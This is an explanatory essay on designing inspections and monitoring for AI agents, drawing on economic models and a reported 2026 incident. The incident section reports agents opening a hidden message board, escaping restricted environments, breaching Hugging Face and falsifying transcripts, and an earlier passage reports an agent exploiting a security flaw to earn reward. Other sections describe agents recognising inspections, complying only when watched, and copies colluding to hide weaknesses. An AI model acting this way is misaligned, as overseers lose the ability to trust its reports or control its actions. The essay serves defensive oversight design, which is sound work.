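When both purposes matter, the best policy can combine inspections at a set time with inspections at random times. Each firm gets a quiet period after an inspection, which Varas and colleagues call a "holiday". When it ends, the inspector examines a fraction of the firms and moves the rest to a pool, where they are inspected at random with a constant hazard rate. In the example, if the quiet period lasts three weeks, the inspector would have to examine 35% of firms when it ends, then 10% of the pool per week.

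The case for periodic review is stronger when inspections are cheap and information is valuable, because an inspector who looks often in order to learn already gives the firm enough reason to work. Random inspection becomes more attractive when effort is expensive for the firm. Varas and colleagues also cite a natural field experiment in which companies that US safety officials inspected at random had 9.4% fewer injuries than companies they did not inspect. The experiment shows that inspections can work, but not that random inspections work better than scheduled ones.

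### How the task affects the best schedule

Predictable inspection can deter better than random inspection, even when the inspector can commit to an inspection policy. Achim and Knoepfle cite a result that random inspections suit an agent that must avoid a breakdown, while predictable ones suit an agent that must achieve a breakthrough.

In the model behind this result, the agent's project ends if the agent fails an inspection, work produces a breakthrough, or neglect causes a breakdown. An inspection planned for month 10 matters only if the project lasts that long. In a maintenance job, a neglectful agent expects a breakdown to end the project early, so a distant inspection is little threat. In a research job, neglect delays the breakthrough and prolongs the project, so a distant inspection remains a threat.

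Each side therefore has an effective discount rate, which combines ordinary impatience with the chance that the project ends. Suppose that in a maintenance job this rate is 10% a month for a neglectful agent and 5% for the company, because the company plans on an agent that works and so prevents breakdowns. The table compares an inspection in month 10 with one held in either month 5 or month 15, decided by a coin toss.

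| Effective discount rate | Value today of an event in month 10 | Average value today, month 5 or 15 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% a month | 0.368 | 0.415 | 13% |
| 5% a month | 0.607 | 0.626 | 3% |

For maintenance, the 10% row gives the threat to the agent and the 5% row gives the company's expected inspection cost. Inspecting at random by coin toss therefore gives 13% more deterrence than periodic inspection for 3% more cost. For research, the rates are swapped, so the coin toss gives only 3% more deterrence for 13% more cost. If the two rates are equal, random and periodic inspections do equally well.

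Tossing a coin to choose between an inspection at month 5 and one at month 15 would not work by itself, because an agent that passed month 5 without an inspection would know that it was safe from inspection until month 15. A constant hazard rate avoids this problem because an agent that has not yet been inspected always faces the same chance of an inspection in the next period.

These results assume that an inspection always uncovers past neglect. If neglect leaves evidence only gradually, an inspection soon after another is unlikely to find anything new, and the company does better to start with a quiet period of

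ln(1 + δ/g)/δ

Here δ is the rate at which neglect leaves evidence, and g is the gap between the two discount rates, which is 5% a month in the maintenance example. If evidence takes two months to appear on average, δ is 0.5 and the quiet period is 4.8 months (assuming that undetected neglect is worth twice as much to the agent as honest work). If evidence appears ten times as fast, the quiet period is less than a month. When the quiet period ends, the company inspects with some probability, and afterwards it inspects at a constant hazard rate.

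When the gap between the rates is small, regular inspections are best even for maintenance. But if an agent can repair the signs of neglect shortly before an inspection, random timing matters again.

### Inspectors who cannot commit

Achim and Knoepfle reach the opposite conclusion from Varas and colleagues because they assume the inspector cannot commit to an inspection policy in advance. The inspector in their model is a regulator that wants a firm to stay compliant and to report any breach. The firm always knows whether it is compliant, but it cannot prevent every breach, even with full effort.

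In the regulator's best equilibrium, it inspects the firm periodically while the firm reports compliance. If the firm reports a breach, the inspections stop, and it pays a fine immediately and then a steady charge until it is compliant again. The initial fine is lower when the breach comes sooner after the last inspection or return to compliance. This discourages the firm from hiding a breach in the hope of fixing it before the next inspection. The firm pays the maximum fine if an inspector finds that it lied.

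The firm reports truthfully in this equilibrium, so the regulator already knows what an inspection will find. It inspects anyway to show that it is still watching. If the regulator misses a scheduled visit, the firm notices and stops making an effort. Nobody would notice a missed random visit, so the regulator would be tempted to skip it.

Predictable inspections can need to be much more frequent than random ones. Suppose that a shock threatens compliance every two months on average, full effort withstands 90% of shocks, both sides discount the future by 5% a month, and the maximum fine equals the cost of 50 months of effort. Under the paper's formulas, the regulator must then inspect about every 4 months. A regulator who could commit to random inspections would need one only every 21 months on average.

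The gap widens when compliance changes quickly, because the firm's state at the next scheduled visit is then weaker evidence of its earlier conduct. A log that an AI agent cannot alter narrows the gap, because evidence of a skipped comparison remains available for months and a late audit can still find it.

The models disagree because each limits the inspector or the agent in a different way. For a company with AI agents, they suggest these schedules:

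| Situation | Schedule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The company mainly needs to know the state of the work | Periodic | Checking that backups can still be restored |
| It can commit, and neglect causes failures | Random, at a constant rate | Auditing routine migrations |
| It can commit, and good work ends the project sooner | Periodic | Reviewing a research agent each month |
| Evidence of neglect builds up slowly | A quiet period, then random or periodic | Auditing the quality of a large codebase |
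| It cannot commit, but the agent notices missed inspections | Periodic, with lower penalties for early reports | A team that cuts reviews when it is busy |

### Illegal fish sales in Chile

*Enforcing Regulation under Illicit Adaptation* (Gonzalez Lira and Mobarak, 2018) tested predictable and unpredictable inspections on people with a strong reason to evade them. Chile bans the sale of Pacific hake, a popular and badly overfished species, each September while the fish reproduce. The study was conducted with the national fisheries service during the 2015 ban. Inspectors could confiscate illegal fish and fine the seller $200.

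The experiment covered 106 circuits, which are groups of vendors that move together between outdoor markets on different days. The researchers randomly assigned 83 circuits to inspection. In 39 of these, inspectors came at regular times, such as Monday and Wednesday at 9 a.m., and in 44 they followed a schedule that was harder to predict. The researchers also varied whether inspectors visited a circuit once or twice a week.

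The researchers measured sales by sending trained shoppers to pose as customers and try to buy hake. The table shows the change in the share of stalls selling it, compared with markets with neither inspections nor an information campaign.

| Type of inspection | Fresh hake on display | Hake in any form |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable | −9.2 points | −6.0 points |
| Unpredictable | −24.3 points | −19.2 points |
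| Twice a week | −6.3 points | −7.0 points |
| Once a week | −19.8 points | −16.2 points |

The results for predictable and twice-weekly visits are statistically indistinguishable from no effect. Overall, there is good evidence that unpredictable visits worked, but weaker evidence that they worked better than predictable ones, because the two estimates for hake in any form differ by 13 points and each has a margin of error of 16 to 18 points.

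Some vendors adapted by hiding the fish and selling it to customers who asked. Others put fresh fish on ice and claimed they had frozen it in August, when sales were legal. The ban covered frozen hake too, but inspectors were less likely to fine vendors who made this claim. Among stalls that still sold hake, the share selling it as frozen rose from 1.5% at the start of September to 71% in the last week.

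Hiding was about 3.5 times as common when visits were both frequent and predictable as under any other schedule. Gonzalez Lira and Mobarak had expected frequent visits to stop vendors from moving their illegal sales to other days. They suggest that vendors instead used the extra visits to learn the inspectors' routine and its loopholes more quickly.

Fewer inspections aren't always better. When inspectors accept a false excuse, more visits give vendors more practice at using it, so inspectors should close that loophole before visiting more often. The unpredictable schedule was affordable, adding about 10% to the programme's costs.

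Official inspection records would have missed much of the hidden fish and so overstated the success of enforcement. A company that counts only the violations its inspectors find has the same problem, because the count falls whether the agent complies or learns what inspectors overlook.

An information campaign aimed at customers cut sales of hake in any form by 13 points. The researchers found no hiding or false freezing where they ran only this campaign. Reducing the gain from a violation gives sellers less to hide. For the migration agent, the equivalent would be to stop rewarding early completion.

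### Inspecting to learn where violations occur

A company can also use inspection results to decide where to inspect next, but those results cover only the places it has already inspected. Che, Kim and Mierendorff (2026), in *Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment*, describe how New York City used its records to predict where landlords had illegally divided homes into smaller units. The share of inspections that found conditions bad enough for an order to vacate then rose from 13% to more than 70%. This shows that inspectors chose buildings well, but it doesn't measure how many dangerous buildings they never visited.

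In the model, the environment switches unpredictably between high and low risk, and violations are possible only when the risk is high. A detected violation proves that the risk is high. A period of inspection without a detection is evidence that the risk is low, but this evidence goes out of date once inspection stops.

Suppose that a type of migration has a 1% chance per day of becoming risky and, once risky, a 4% chance per day of becoming safe again. Without inspections, it is risky 20% of the time. Suppose also that full inspection would catch a violation every two days on average while the risk is high. A long clean record then reduces the estimated chance of high risk to about 2%. After two weeks without inspections, that estimate rises to 11%.

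Che and colleagues find that an inspector who uses the data only to decide whether today's inspection is worthwhile gains nothing in the long run over one who ignores the data. This is easiest to see when the average risk is high enough to justify constant inspection, so the inspector who ignores the data always inspects. The inspector who uses the data inspects less only when the expected harm from not inspecting has fallen to the cost of an inspection, so the saving on inspections equals the extra harm.

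The best policy therefore includes some inspections that would not be worthwhile just for the harm they prevent today, because they show when the risk has changed. Suppose a company can inspect 40 migrations a week, and chooses 30 by predicted risk and 10 at random from the rest. If 5% of the rest contain a new kind of violation, the random sample has a 40% chance of including at least one in the first week and an 87% chance within four weeks.

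An inspector's desire to learn can also partly replace commitment. In the ordinary inspection game, the agent violates just often enough to keep the inspector indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting. An inspector who also wants data will inspect at lower violation rates, so agents violate less often. However, Che and colleagues show that this benefit disappears if agents see the same detection records as the inspector, because the agents can then tell when inspection is likely. A company should therefore prevent its agents from seeing its inspection history and risk scores.

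### What could stand in for a fine or dismissal

These studies concern firms, workers, vendors and regulators, and none tests an AI agent. The first difficulty in applying them to one is finding something that works as a penalty.

During training, a low score can replace a fine. Reinforcement learning makes behaviour more likely when it earns a higher score. If skipping the comparison scores 1 when unseen and −9 when caught, and the company catches 11% of cases, skipping averages −0.1 and complying averages 0. Training should then favour compliance, even if the agent doesn't understand or fear the penalty.

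However, the advice to combine rare inspection with a harsh penalty does not apply well to agents that learn by trial and error, because they have to experience the penalty to learn from it. At an inspection rate of 1%, there is a 37% chance that 100 violations in a row go undetected, and each one reinforces the habit. If an agent can distinguish inspected runs from the others, it may also learn to comply only when inspected.

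After training, a penalty can affect how the agent behaves now only if the agent anticipates it. The company can withdraw permissions, require more approvals or replace the model. These steps protect the company from further harm, but they deter the agent only if its training has made it act as though it wants to avoid them.

Continued work can also be a reward. *Midterm Review* (Cetemen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies an employer who cannot pay large bonuses and instead uses an interim review to decide an employee's future. Under the best policy, the employer dismisses an employee who performs poorly and gives one who performs better easier terms for the remaining work. The employer has too little evidence to judge by if the review comes very early, and too little future work to offer as a reward if it comes late.

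Giving an agent more autonomy after good work resembles this policy, but it motivates only an agent that values autonomy or continued operation. An agent that cares only about its current task loses nothing if it is dismissed after the task ends, and at step 39 of the migration only the final report remains.

Training an agent to value its own continuation, so that the threat of dismissal deters it, would be risky because the same motive would give it a reason to hide mistakes and resist being switched off. The agent in the off-switch game accepts a shutdown partly because it has no such motive. Penalties during training and limits on permissions do not require the agent to value its own continuation.

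### When copies share one policy

A regulator usually oversees many firms that decide independently, whereas a company may run 1,000 copies of one model that respond to similar situations in similar ways.

Suppose that 1,000 copies of an agent each do one migration a day, and the average violation rate is 2%. If the violations are independent, about 20 copies violate each day. If the same unusual condition affects every copy, all 1,000 might violate on one day in 50 and none on the other days. The average is the same, but the bad day could cause 50 times as much damage as a typical day with independent violations.

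Shared behaviour also makes inspection more informative. If the migrations run one after another, a company that inspects 11% of them will find the problem after about nine migrations on average and can stop the rest. One discovery can also help the company correct every copy. Even when violations are scattered at random, if the copies share a violation rate of 2%, inspecting 150 runs from any of them gives a 95% chance of finding at least one violation.

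Some assumptions of the economic models fail when many copies of an agent share a policy. Che and colleagues assume that each potential violator is too small to consider how its action will affect future inspections. But 1,000 copies with a shared policy could consider this effect, for example by avoiding violations that would reveal a weakness the other copies could use. Copies can also share what they learn through common memory or further training. In Chile, about 4% of vendors in uninspected markets close to inspected ones were hiding or falsely freezing fish, while no vendors in markets farther away were doing so.

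### When an agent can recognise an inspection

The inspection game assumes that the agent chooses before it knows whether the company will inspect. If the agent can often tell, the average inspection rate matters less than the rate it expects when it sees no sign of an inspection. In the first example, that rate has to stay above 10%.

| How often the agent guesses correctly | Share of runs the company must inspect |
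|---|---|
| 50% (no better than chance) | 10% |
| 80% | 31% |
| 95% | 68% |
| 99% | 92% |

A company can avoid this problem by choosing which runs to audit after they have finished, because nothing in a run can reveal a choice that hasn't been made. The agent may still know that audits are possible. This method also cannot stop an irreversible act, so the migration would still need a gate before step 39. Whether to announce or conceal inspections is a separate choice.

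An agent that recognises a test can also make the result misleading. In Cetemen and Dilmé (2026), in *Dynamic Test Design*, an employer has a worker on probation and wants to keep good workers and dismiss bad ones. A bad worker sees which test the employer has chosen and can imitate a good worker at a cost. The test reveals the difference only if

pass rate × gain from passing + fail rate × loss from failing ≤ cost of imitation

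Suppose passing is worth 10 more to a bad worker than staying on probation, and the worker loses 1 for each day it imitates a good worker. A test that can only lead to a pass must then have a pass rate of at most 10% per day, so a good worker waits at least ten days on average. With a higher pass rate, the bad worker would imitate the good one, and a pass would no longer distinguish them.

Cetemen and Dilmé find that the employer either accepts a costly delay and decides correctly, or decides at once and risks a mistake. Imitation may take an AI agent very little effort, so a clean record from tests it can recognise is weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. The model assumes that types are fixed and that imitation is a deliberate choice, and both assumptions may be false for a language model.

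### The case for and against using these models

The case for random audits does not depend on an AI agent having human motives. Training changes behaviour through rewards, so an agent can learn to exploit a predictable gap in inspection, as vendors in Chile did. Even if incentives turn out not to matter, random audits still find honest errors and give the company an unbiased estimate of how often each kind of violation occurs.

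The case against relying on these precise numbers is that an inspection rate of 11% would be only as reliable as the guesses used to calculate it. The company does not know whether a violation is worth 1 to the agent or whether a penalty is worth −9, and the agent may have no stable values of this kind. It may also behave differently in situations that its training did not cover.

The table uses the costs from the first example to compare an agent that complies when the company inspects 11% of migrations with one that violates in 5% of them whatever the company does. Mistaking either agent for the other can be expensive.

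| Company's average loss per migration | Inspects 11% | Inspects every migration |
|---|---|---|
| Agent responds to inspection | 0.22 | 2.00 |
| Agent violates in 5% regardless | 4.67 | 2.00 |

If the agent doesn't respond to inspection, each inspection is worth only the harm it directly prevents, as with the gates for honest mistakes. The company should then inspect every migration if the violation rate is above 2%, and none for this purpose if the rate is below 2%.

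The company can test which case applies by telling the agent different inspection rates in simulated migrations and recording how often it skips the comparison. It would need about 2,300 runs at each rate to have an 80% chance of detecting a statistically significant fall from 2% to 1%. The simulations must be realistic enough that the agent doesn't recognise them, or the test will measure only how it behaves under observation. Until the company finds that the agent's behaviour clearly responds to the inspection rate, it should set the rate by the violations that inspectors catch.

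## How public and private actions change oversight

An agent can respond to an inspection rate only if it knows that inspections happen. In the rest of a task, too, what each side does depends partly on what it thinks the other side can see.

### Who sees what in the migration

Suppose the company splits the database migration between two agents, one that moves the records and one that prepares the mailing.

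| Action | Who observes it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The first agent copies records with logged commands, knowing that the reviewer reads the log | Agent and reviewer | Public |
| It drafts three versions of the consent script in temporary storage and deletes two | The agent | Private to the agent |
| It tells the second agent to treat blanks as consent, in a channel nobody records | Both agents | Public between the agents, hidden from the reviewer |
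| The reviewer compares 200 records at night without leaving a trace | The reviewer | Private to the reviewer |
| The agent runs a command that a hidden log records | Agent and reviewer, but the agent thinks it is unobserved | Neither public nor private |

A hidden log gives the reviewer the same evidence as an open one, but it deters the agent only if the agent suspects the log exists.

The reviewer often sees only a noisy signal of an agent's action. For example, an agent can report "all records match" whether it compared the records carefully or didn't compare them at all.

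A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. If two managers each find the same alert in their inbox, both know about the problem, but neither can be sure that the other has read the message. Reading it together in a meeting removes that doubt, which matters when neither manager wants to act alone.

### Shared signals and separate signals

In a repeated game, the same parties face the same choice repeatedly, so each can respond to what happened earlier. *The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion* (Askenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues, 2024) describes the general case, in which each party receives its own signal after every round and the actions taken determine how likely each combination of signals is. Monitoring is public if all parties receive the same signal, and perfect if that signal also reveals the actions themselves.

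Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti (1990) analysed public monitoring in *Toward a Theory of Discounted Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*. Because both sides see the same history, both can base their next move on it. The value of a plan to each party then splits into two parts:

Value = (1 − δ) × today's payoff + δ × average promised value

Here δ is the weight on the future, and the promised value depends on today's signal. Each promised value must be the value of some equilibrium, which rules out threats that nobody would carry out. This reduces the endless game to a one-round problem of finding actions for today, and a promised value for each signal, such that neither side gains by deviating.

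Suppose an agent does one migration a week. Customers complain after 10% of migrations in which it compares the records and 40% of those in which it doesn't. Skipping the comparison is worth 1 to the agent. After a complaint, the company imposes extra approvals, which the agent has been trained to avoid. Skipping raises the chance of this penalty by 30 percentage points, so to deter skipping, the penalty must be at least 1/0.3, or about 3.3 (ignoring the delay before it arrives). An agent that always compares still incurs the penalty after 10% of migrations, an average loss of 0.33 per migration. But the company and the agent both see the complaint, so both know why the approvals have begun.

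Separate signals make a joint response harder. Suppose the agent stops only if both the security team and the data team withdraw its access, and a team that withdraws access alone loses a day's work. Each team has its own alarm, which sounds in 90% of migrations with a violation and 10% of the others. Violations occur in 2% of migrations, and the two alarms' errors are independent.

When one team's alarm sounds, the chance of a violation is 16%, and the chance that the other team's alarm also sounded is only 22%. If both teams watch a single alarm instead, the chance of a violation when it sounds is still 16%, but each team knows that the other has the same warning. The shared alarm provides no more information about the agent, but the teams can agree in advance to act on it.

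Separate signals also weaken the motive to punish. If everyone expects the agent to comply, a reviewer who privately sees a bad sign will attribute it to noise. The reviewer then has little reason to start a burdensome response that nobody else expects.

These theories assume that players calculate their best actions, but programs that learn by trial and error can reach some of the same outcomes. Askenazi-Golan and colleagues prove that programs that remember only a fixed number of recent rounds can learn equilibria based on a shared history, even if they start without full knowledge of the payoffs. For Q-learning, a common method that keeps a table of how well each action has worked, the proof also requires the programs to start close to the equilibrium.

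The paper warns that pricing programs could learn to keep prices high together. A shared history supports many outcomes, some of them bad for outsiders. Agents that can observe one another might likewise learn to protect each other's shortcuts, so a company should not assume that letting its agents see more of each other's actions helps its reviewers.

### Reading a shared signal with a private action

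Even when everyone sees the same signal, a party's private knowledge of its own action can help it interpret that signal. In *Efficiency in Repeated Games Revisited*, Kandori and Obara (2006) showed that parties can sometimes do better by using this knowledge than with any strategy based on the shared record alone. In their strategies, a party varies its action at random. The shared signal reveals more about the other party after some of these actions than after others, and the first party punishes only when the signal was revealing.

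A reviewer could apply the idea to steps 36–38 of the migration, where the agent has to compare every record. A report of "match" is weak evidence that the agent did so, because an agent that skipped the comparison would report the same thing. So in 12% of migrations, chosen at random, the reviewer secretly alters one new record before step 36. An agent that compares the records would find the altered one, say, 95% of the time, while an agent that skipped the comparison would still report a match, and only the reviewer would know that the report is wrong.

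In the inspection game, skipping is worth 1 if the company misses it and −9 if the company catches it. The chance of being caught is now 12%, so skipping is worth 0.88 × 1 − 0.12 × 9 = −0.2 on average. An honest agent overlooks the altered record in 0.6% of all migrations. If it receives the same 10-point penalty, it loses 0.06 on average, so honesty is still the better choice.

The altered record must not appear in any log the agent can read, and the reviewer has to restore it before step 39. A wrongly penalised agent also can't tell from the shared record what it was penalised for, which is a disadvantage if the company wants the agent to learn from its mistakes.

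### Waiting for more evidence

More or faster information can make cooperation harder to sustain. *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce, 1991) separates three things that people often confuse: how patient the parties are, how quickly they can change their actions, and how long information takes to reach them. Patience helps sustain cooperation, but quick reactions can undermine it because the parties then respond to very little evidence at a time and often punish honest behaviour. Withholding information and releasing it in batches can restore cooperation.

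When parties react very quickly to signals, they can still sustain cooperation if the signals are rare bad events, such as breakdowns, but not if they are rare good events, such as discoveries, because an hour without a discovery is almost no evidence of neglect.

Suppose each step of honest work looks bad 10% of the time and each step of careless work 40% of the time, independently of the other steps. A reviewer pools the evidence from ten steps and flags the run if enough of them look bad.

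| Bad signs needed to flag the run | Honest runs flagged | Careless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (each step judged singly) | 65% | 99% |
| 2 | 26% | 95% |
| 3 | 7% | 83% |
| 4 | 1.3% | 62% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 37% |

Requiring four bad signs to flag a run avoids flagging nearly all honest runs and still catches most careless ones. The rule is less effective against an agent that takes a single careless step. In an otherwise honest run, one such step raises the chance of a flag by 11.6 percentage points if the reviewer judges each step separately, but by only 1.3 points under the four-sign rule.

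The company can make up for this with a penalty about nine times as large. An honest agent still loses only about a sixth as much to false flags as it would if the reviewer judged each step separately, because false flags are about 50 times rarer. The gain depends on errors being independent, but a single misread instruction can make four honest steps look bad together.

The agent also must not see the running count, because knowing it can weaken the incentive to be careful. The reviewer flags the agent if at least four of its ten steps look bad. If the first six looked fine, the agent will be flagged only if all four remaining steps look bad, which has a 2.6% chance even if it is careless from then on. If four steps have already looked bad, it will be flagged however careful it is afterwards.

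Pooling delays the verdict. If the company pools steps 26 to 35 of the migration, the verdict arrives after the agent has emailed the customers at step 35. The company can avoid this by acting on evidence immediately when it needs to prevent harm, for example by holding the email after one suspicious sign, and waiting for the full batch before it uses the same evidence to change the agent's score or permissions.

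Tian (2026), in *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments*, makes a related distinction between the capacity to monitor and the policy for using what monitoring finds. In Tian's model, better monitoring gives the designer more options, but disclosing everything isn't necessarily the best one. This result holds only if the designer can commit to a policy. A manager who can't resist acting on a bad sign loses the benefit of pooling, and might do better to receive the reports in batches.

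### Working for appearances

An agent that knows which of its actions a reviewer sees may choose those actions for how they look. *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Prat, 2005) studies an expert who wants to appear competent. If the employer observes the expert's decisions directly, the expert has a reason to ignore useful private information and do what people expect a competent expert to do.

Suppose a standard conversion script suits 80% of databases and the rest need a custom one. Half of all agents always recognise which script is right, and the other half are right 70% of the time. An agent doesn't know which half it is in. Agents choose correctly 85% of the time on average if they follow their own judgement, and 80% of the time if they always use the standard script.

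Now suppose the reviewer sees which script the agent chose but not how the migration turned out. Weaker agents choose custom scripts more often because they mistake ordinary databases for unusual ones. A reviewer who starts out 50% confident that the agent is able therefore drops to 34% after seeing a custom script and rises to 56% after seeing a standard one. An agent that wants a good rating will use the standard script even when the database looks unusual. Once every agent does so, 20% of migrations go wrong instead of 15%, and the choice of script no longer helps the reviewer tell able agents from weaker ones.

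If the reviewer also learns the result, a correct choice raises the estimate to 59% and a wrong one lowers it to zero, so the agent does best by following its own judgement. Prat similarly finds that observing actions and results can be complementary. The danger is greatest when a company scores an agent on how its steps look and never learns whether they worked.

*Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) describes another distortion. When a job has several parts and the employer can measure only some of them, strongly rewarding those parts draws effort away from the rest. Suppose the agent has an hour to compare records. An ordinary record takes one minute to check, and a record with a blank consent field takes three, because the agent has to find the customer's original form. If the agent is scored on the number of records it compares, it will check 60 ordinary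 records and none with a blank consent field, so the log will look excellent even though the consent fault remains.

Raising the reward per record would strengthen this preference. Holmström and Milgrom suggest weaker rewards for the measured part, or dividing the work so that strong rewards apply only to jobs in which every important part can be measured. The company could score one agent on the ordinary records and give the blanks to another agent whose score does not depend on speed.

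Measuring only results has the opposite weakness. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes an agent that was asked to recreate a program during training. It used a security flaw to reach the original, copied it and received a positive reward. Because the score measured only the finished program, training reinforced the shortcut. Prat's expert and this agent both responded to the part of their work that was judged. A score should therefore use evidence of both results and method, and the company needs to check regularly what the score leaves out.

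### Announced and covert checks

The reviewer's own actions can also be public or private. Visible checks make the agent behave well while they last, and the reviewer can use covert checks to find out how it behaves the rest of the time.

Suppose an agent would violate a rule in 2% of 1,000 migrations if it noticed no reviewer, but complies whenever it notices one. If the company visibly checks 100 migrations, it prevents about two violations but finds none, and could easily conclude that there are none in the other 900, where about 18 still occur. If it checks 100 covertly, it finds about two, which gives it a correct estimate of the violation rate and a reason to look further.

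*Visible or Covert?* (Wallimann, Brütsch and Huber, 2026) compared uniformed and plain-clothes ticket inspections on Swiss buses, where passengers board without showing a ticket and inspectors make spot checks. The data were 178,686 inspection records from 2025 from PostAuto, the country's largest regional bus operator. The researchers grouped the records by bus line, month, time of day and type of inspection. Inspectors wore uniforms in 6.9% of these groups and plain clothes in the rest.

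Plainclothes inspectors caught an average of 0.61 fare evaders an hour, compared with 0.41 for uniformed inspectors. But PostAuto did not assign uniforms at random, and uniformed checks were more common on lines serving larger populations and more travelcard holders. The researchers therefore used a causal forest, a machine-learning method that estimates an effect by comparing otherwise similar cases. They adjusted for 71 characteristics of the lines and their surroundings, including earlier inspection activity.

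After this adjustment, uniforms reduced detections by 0.156 an hour (95% confidence interval about 0.10 to 0.21). That is roughly 26% of the overall average, or one fewer evader caught every six and a half hours of inspection. A rule for choosing the type of inspection recommended plain clothes in 91.8% of contexts.

The result depends on the assumption that no unrecorded factor influenced both the choice of clothing and the number of evaders. Even if that assumption holds, the result doesn't show that plain clothes reduce fare evasion, because the rule was designed to maximise detections. Wallimann and colleagues interpret the lower count partly as deterrence, since some passengers may buy a ticket when they see a uniform. Others may get off. The data cover only journeys with an inspection, so they can't show whether passengers pay more often in the days after a visible inspection.

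A company that wants deterrence as well as detection can announce that it makes covert checks but keep the individual checks secret. *Randomization to Reduce Terror Threats at Large Venues* (Kantor and Roberts, 2025) describes two devices for stadium security. Visitors touch a visible device that selects some of them for a further search, while a hidden device sets off random alarms in a metal detector. The visible device lets visitors see that the guard doesn't choose who is selected. Similarly, a company could publish its audit rate and let outsiders verify the random selection of runs, without revealing to the agents which runs were selected.

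Purely random checks leave gaps. Kantor and Roberts give the example of a federal recommendation to recheck a random 10% of employees each year, which would leave about 35% of employees without a recheck after ten years. If a company has ten channels through which its agents could exchange messages, it should inspect all ten in a random order before inspecting any of them again, so that none goes unexamined for years.

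### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running internal tests of the agents' ability to exploit security flaws and had meant to isolate most of them from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of those agents later joined the attack.

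The agents could see one another's actions on the board, but those actions were in effect hidden from the people responsible for the agents. This let the agents do things together that none could have done alone. Some deliberately risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. A reviewer who read one agent's transcript might have noticed odd behaviour but would not have seen the scale of the project.

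OpenAI staff had seen the board before the company opened a security incident on 5 July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first message to 12 May, during training, and reports that an internal team observed an agent using the board in late May. According to Axios, a security alert on 27 June led responders to the board again, and on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. When the July incident was opened, the board's existence was "not apparent to the leaders" in charge of the response. They rebuilt the affected service, which erased the board as a side effect, and by 8 July the agents had created a new one.

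The signal had thus reached parts of OpenAI without becoming common knowledge among the people who could act on it. The messages were stored, which is how METR could count most of them afterwards, but storing them did not solve this problem by itself.

The agents' beliefs about who was watching also influenced what they did. METR found that they expected the automatic scorer to read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating, though OpenAI had not built that check. Because of this expectation, the agents looked for ways to make their cheating appear legitimate, including changing the record. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained falsified passages, all small in scale.

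The investigators saw no successful changes to the original source of the transcripts. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. Even so, the episode suggests that agents that expect a check may put their effort into passing it rather than behaving well, so the company should secure the records before it tells agents that reviewers will read them.

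OpenAI points out that communication between agents is not a problem in itself, since it trains some agents to work together using a dedicated tool. The agents on the board were mostly stuck, and 93% of the tasks they discussed there came from a set of 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. An official channel for reporting tasks as impossible might have reduced the demand for a secret one, although nobody has tested this.

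The investigation covered mainly the week from 7 July, and some messages were missing from its data. METR had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable, and it did not assess how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. The agents involved in the incident came mainly from an unreleased research model running with reduced safeguards, so the incident doesn't show how often agents in ordinary use open hidden channels. It still shows that technical barriers between agents can fail on a large scale when there is no monitoring to back them up.

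OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring. Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026) reports that the company's monitors for misaligned behaviour were not running during the July evaluations. When OpenAI replayed the agents' recorded behaviour with its new monitors, they raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped their restricted environment. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*, that was more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face. Nobody outside OpenAI has published a validation of the replay, and it probably overstates the monitors' performance because OpenAI had used its knowledge of the incident to improve them.

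Better evidence comes from a real case in September, when a model in training reached the internet from an environment that OpenAI had tried to isolate. The monitors flagged the incident within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later.

The new system also sends a random 5% of the activity its first filter doesn't flag to a second, more thorough check. Random sampling works well against large groups. More than 50 agents posted on the July board within a few hours of its first message. If the company samples 5% of agents independently, it has a 92% chance of picking at least one of 50, but only a 5% chance of picking an agent that misbehaves alone.

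### Choosing what to make public

For the migration, the company might decide as follows.

| Action | Who sees it, and when | What the company tells the agents |
|---|---|---|
| Sending email, deleting data | The reviewer, before it happens | That the action needs approval |
| Drafts and temporary work | The reviewer, in an audit or after a fault | That the company keeps them but does not score them |
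| Messages between agents | The agents on the task and a monitor, as they are sent | Which channel to use, and that the company records it |
| Audits of finished runs | The reviewer, after the run | The audit rate, but not which runs |
| Altered test records | The reviewer alone, until the test is over | That such tests occur |
| Alarms about an agent | Every team that can stop it, at once | Nothing until the company acts |

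Drafts are the hardest case. An agent that knows reviewers will score its drafts may avoid unusual but sensible approaches, as the expert in Prat's model does. If nobody keeps the drafts, the agent can hide work in them. A reasonable compromise is to store the drafts without scoring them, and to treat the agent's written reasoning the same way. The agent may still doubt that its drafts are unscored. The company can test this by telling the agent in some simulated migrations that drafts are scored and in others that they aren't, then comparing the drafts.

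A recorded channel will not keep agents from communicating through other channels. The company also has to limit what each agent can write to, and it has to look for messages in places meant for other purposes. It shouldn't make the recorded channel so inconvenient that agents gain a lot by avoiding it.

Keeping test records secret protects the test but can mislead colleagues. A second reviewer who finds an altered record might report a fault that doesn't exist, or correct the record and spoil the test. At least one other person should know about each alteration, and the company should keep a sealed list that both can open before step 39.

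Sending an alarm to several teams does not make it common knowledge. The company can ask each team to confirm that it has read the alarm, show each confirmation to the other teams, and pause the agent if any confirmation is missing after an hour. The alarm should also include earlier reports about the same behaviour, so responders can see whether another team has already noticed it.
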